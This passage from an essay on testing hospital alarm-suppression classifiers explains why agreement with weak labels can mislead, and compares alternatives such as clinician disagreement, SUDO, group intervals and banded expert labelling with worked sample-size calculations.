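With 68% agreement, this gives an estimated model accuracy of 95% if the labels are 70% accurate, and 70% if the labels are 95% accurate. The calculation becomes unstable when the labels are poor. If they are 60% accurate, the denominator is 0.2, so a two-point error in the measured agreement changes the model's estimated accuracy by ten points. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the hardest alarms.

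The labels' errors and the model's errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the labels and the model are each right for 80% of the alarms, they agree on 68% when their errors are independent, on all of them when they always make the same mistakes, and on 60% when they never err on the same alarm. In Philadelphia, the oxygen classifier and many of the labelling functions used the same oxygen readings, so a misleading reading could make both wrong, and agreement would then overstate the accuracy of both.

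### Simulated alarm classifiers

The easiest way to find these weaknesses would be to apply the rule to models whose true quality is known. Pugh did this in the dissertation with simulated systems of different accuracy, and presents the experiment as a demonstration that the method is useful.

However, two equally accurate systems can differ greatly on hard cases, so overall accuracy is not enough to define a robust system. Suppose 80% of alarms are easy and 20% are hard, and the weak labels are right for 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. The steady system in the table is right for 90% of both groups, while the fragile one is better on easy alarms but much worse on hard ones.

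| | Steady system | Fragile system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy alarms | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy on hard alarms | 90% | 58% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with labels on easy alarms | 86% | 93% |
| Agreement with labels on hard alarms | 66% | 53% |

Agreement falls by 20 percentage points for the steady system and 40 for the fragile one, so the rule passes both. Simulated systems that make errors at the same rate on all alarms could not reveal this problem. A more demanding experiment would include pairs like this one and check whether the method ranks the steady system higher. It would also include systems that share some of the labelling functions' errors, as real classifiers probably do.

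Pugh and colleagues plan to apply the rule to a real classifier, but no study found so far has done so. They also plan to make the labels' confidences more accurate. They acknowledge that the hard cases can reflect any bias in the source data. For example, if a hospital's recordings include few premature babies, the test sets will also include few, even if those babies' alarms are hard to classify.

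### Disagreement between clinicians

Pugh and colleagues mention disagreement between clinicians as an alternative measure of difficulty, and it is a more direct one. With this measure, the labelling functions don't need to cover every pattern, and the clinicians' majority opinion can serve as a label for scoring the model.

How often clinicians disagree about an alarm depends heavily on what they see. The Philadelphia reviewers, who watched video of the child, almost never disagreed about whether an alarm was valid. Clinicians who saw only the monitor's readings would probably disagree more often. The alarms they disagreed about would be the ones that are ambiguous from the data available to the classifier, and the video could supply the correct answer.

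A tester could then separate two kinds of hard alarm, which is not possible with weak labels. A better classifier might correctly judge the alarms that clinicians can already judge from the readings. For alarms that clinicians cannot judge from the readings either, the hospital may need another sensor or a classifier that abstains.

Disagreement among clinicians is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Clinicians may all misread a trace in the same way, and three of them answering a yes-or-no question can only be unanimous or split two to one. Cases that are hard for models can also be easy for people. People classify most of the images in ImageNet-A correctly, so selecting images by human disagreement would have missed most of them.

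Each additional reviewer adds labeling time. Based on Park and colleagues' estimate for one person, three reviewers would need about 165 hours in total to label all the low-oxygen alarms. This would cancel most of the time saved by weak labels, but a hospital could label only a sample.

### Temporary labels from competing models

*SUDO* (2024) estimates how far to trust a clinical model on new data without correct labels for those data. It gives a group of new cases a temporary label, trains a model with it, and repeats this with a different label. The label that produces the best model is the most likely to be right.

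Suppose a classifier marks 200 alarms at a new hospital as suppressible. The tester could train one model with all 200 labelled suppressible and another with all 200 labelled non-suppressible, then compare the two models on alarms with known labels from the original hospital. If the first model does much better, most of the 200 are probably suppressible. If the two do about equally well, the 200 may be a mix of both kinds, and there is less reason to trust the classifier's predictions for them.

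This method doesn't need labelling functions and examines the model's own predictions. The study found that it can be a reliable proxy for performance and help to choose between models. The study tested the method on skin images, tissue samples and clinical reports, so its value for time series is unknown.

Comparing competing models also requires some labelled data from elsewhere, and works best if the classes look similar in both places. If the new hospital's monitors smooth the oxygen reading differently, both temporary labels may fit poorly. The tester could then mistake a difference in equipment for a group of ambiguous alarms. Hospitals most need the method after a large shift, but that is probably when it is least dependable.

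### Intervals for groups of alarms

The intervals that Álvarez and colleagues calculate for groups of cases are a closer replacement for the lower bounds in the graded test sets, because both start from labelling functions. The intervals hold for all groups at once, provided that the estimated error rates behind them are within their stated margins. A tester who looks at one group and thinks part of it seems suspicious can therefore examine that part without weakening the guarantee.

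This could supply the missing check on the ordering. The tester would divide the alarms into groups and calculate an interval for the accuracy of the weak labels in each. If the interval were 90% to 97% for the easiest group and 55% to 75% for the hardest, the labels would clearly be worse in the hardest group. If the intervals overlapped, the evidence would be too weak to use the series.

The experiments give further evidence that Snorkel's confidences are unreliable. On eight public datasets, its calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. Álvarez and colleagues' predictions had lower errors on six of the eight, with errors from 0.07 to 0.30. The comparison favours their method because it used 100 correct labels per dataset and Snorkel used none. None of the datasets consists of hospital alarms.

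A set as small as the 79 low-heart-rate alarms would probably not establish any order, because the intervals are wide for small groups, and labeling the whole set would take fewer than 100 correct labels. Labeling 100 of the 3,265 low-oxygen alarms would take little work compared with labeling them all.

### Separate bands with a few expert labels

A hospital that is willing to obtain some correct labels can repair most of the faults in the graded test sets by changing how it uses them. It would keep the weak labels for sorting the alarms but score the model against expert labels:

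1. Sort the alarms by the confidence of their weak labels.
2. Divide them into five separate bands, so that no alarm is in more than one.
3. Draw a random sample from each band, with a limit on the number of alarms from any one patient.
4. Ask clinicians to label the samples without seeing the weak labels or the model's output.
5. Measure the accuracy of both the weak labels and the model in each band.

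Because the bands do not overlap, easy alarms no longer dilute the results for hard ones. Ordinary tests for comparing independent groups also apply, if few alarms come from the same patient. The expert labels show whether the weak labels become less accurate and, more importantly, whether agreement falls because of the weak labels or because of the model. For example, if the weak labels are 70% accurate in the last band and the model is 95% accurate, the model is sound, but if those figures are reversed, the model is failing.

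With 60 expert labels per band, the tester needs 300 labels. At 54 seconds each, as in the Philadelphia video study, labeling would take about four and a half hours, not counting filming and a physician's second review. A hospital without video could send someone to the bedside for a sample of alarms, or accept less certain labels based on the stored readings.

Sixty labels are enough to detect a large failure. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for a model with 95% accuracy and about 12 for one with 70% accuracy. A drop from 95% in the first band to 70% in the last would be about 3.8 times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A drop to 85% would be only about 1.9 times its standard error, so the tester would need more labels to be confident of it.

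Accuracy can also hide the most important errors, in which the model silences an alarm that should sound. About 19% of the low-oxygen alarms were non-suppressible, so a sample of 60 from a band with this proportion would contain only about 11 of them, too few to measure how often the model makes this error. The tester can sample more heavily from alarms that the functions label non-suppressible and then weight the results to match the whole band.

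Alarms without expert labels can still make the estimate more precise in the easy bands. The tester measures how often the model agrees with the weak labels over the whole band, then adds the model's accuracy minus its agreement in the expert sample. Suppose the model is 95% accurate and its errors are independent of the labels' errors. If 98% of the weak labels in a band are right, this procedure reduces the standard error from 2.8 to 1.8 percentage points. It raises the standard error to 6.2 points in a band where only 70% are right, so the tester should use the expert labels alone there.

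This design still assumes that alarms with uncertain weak labels are hard for models too. The tester can check this by running several unrelated classifiers on the same samples. If they do no worse in the last band than in the first, the bands reflect gaps in the labelling functions rather than the difficulty of the alarms.
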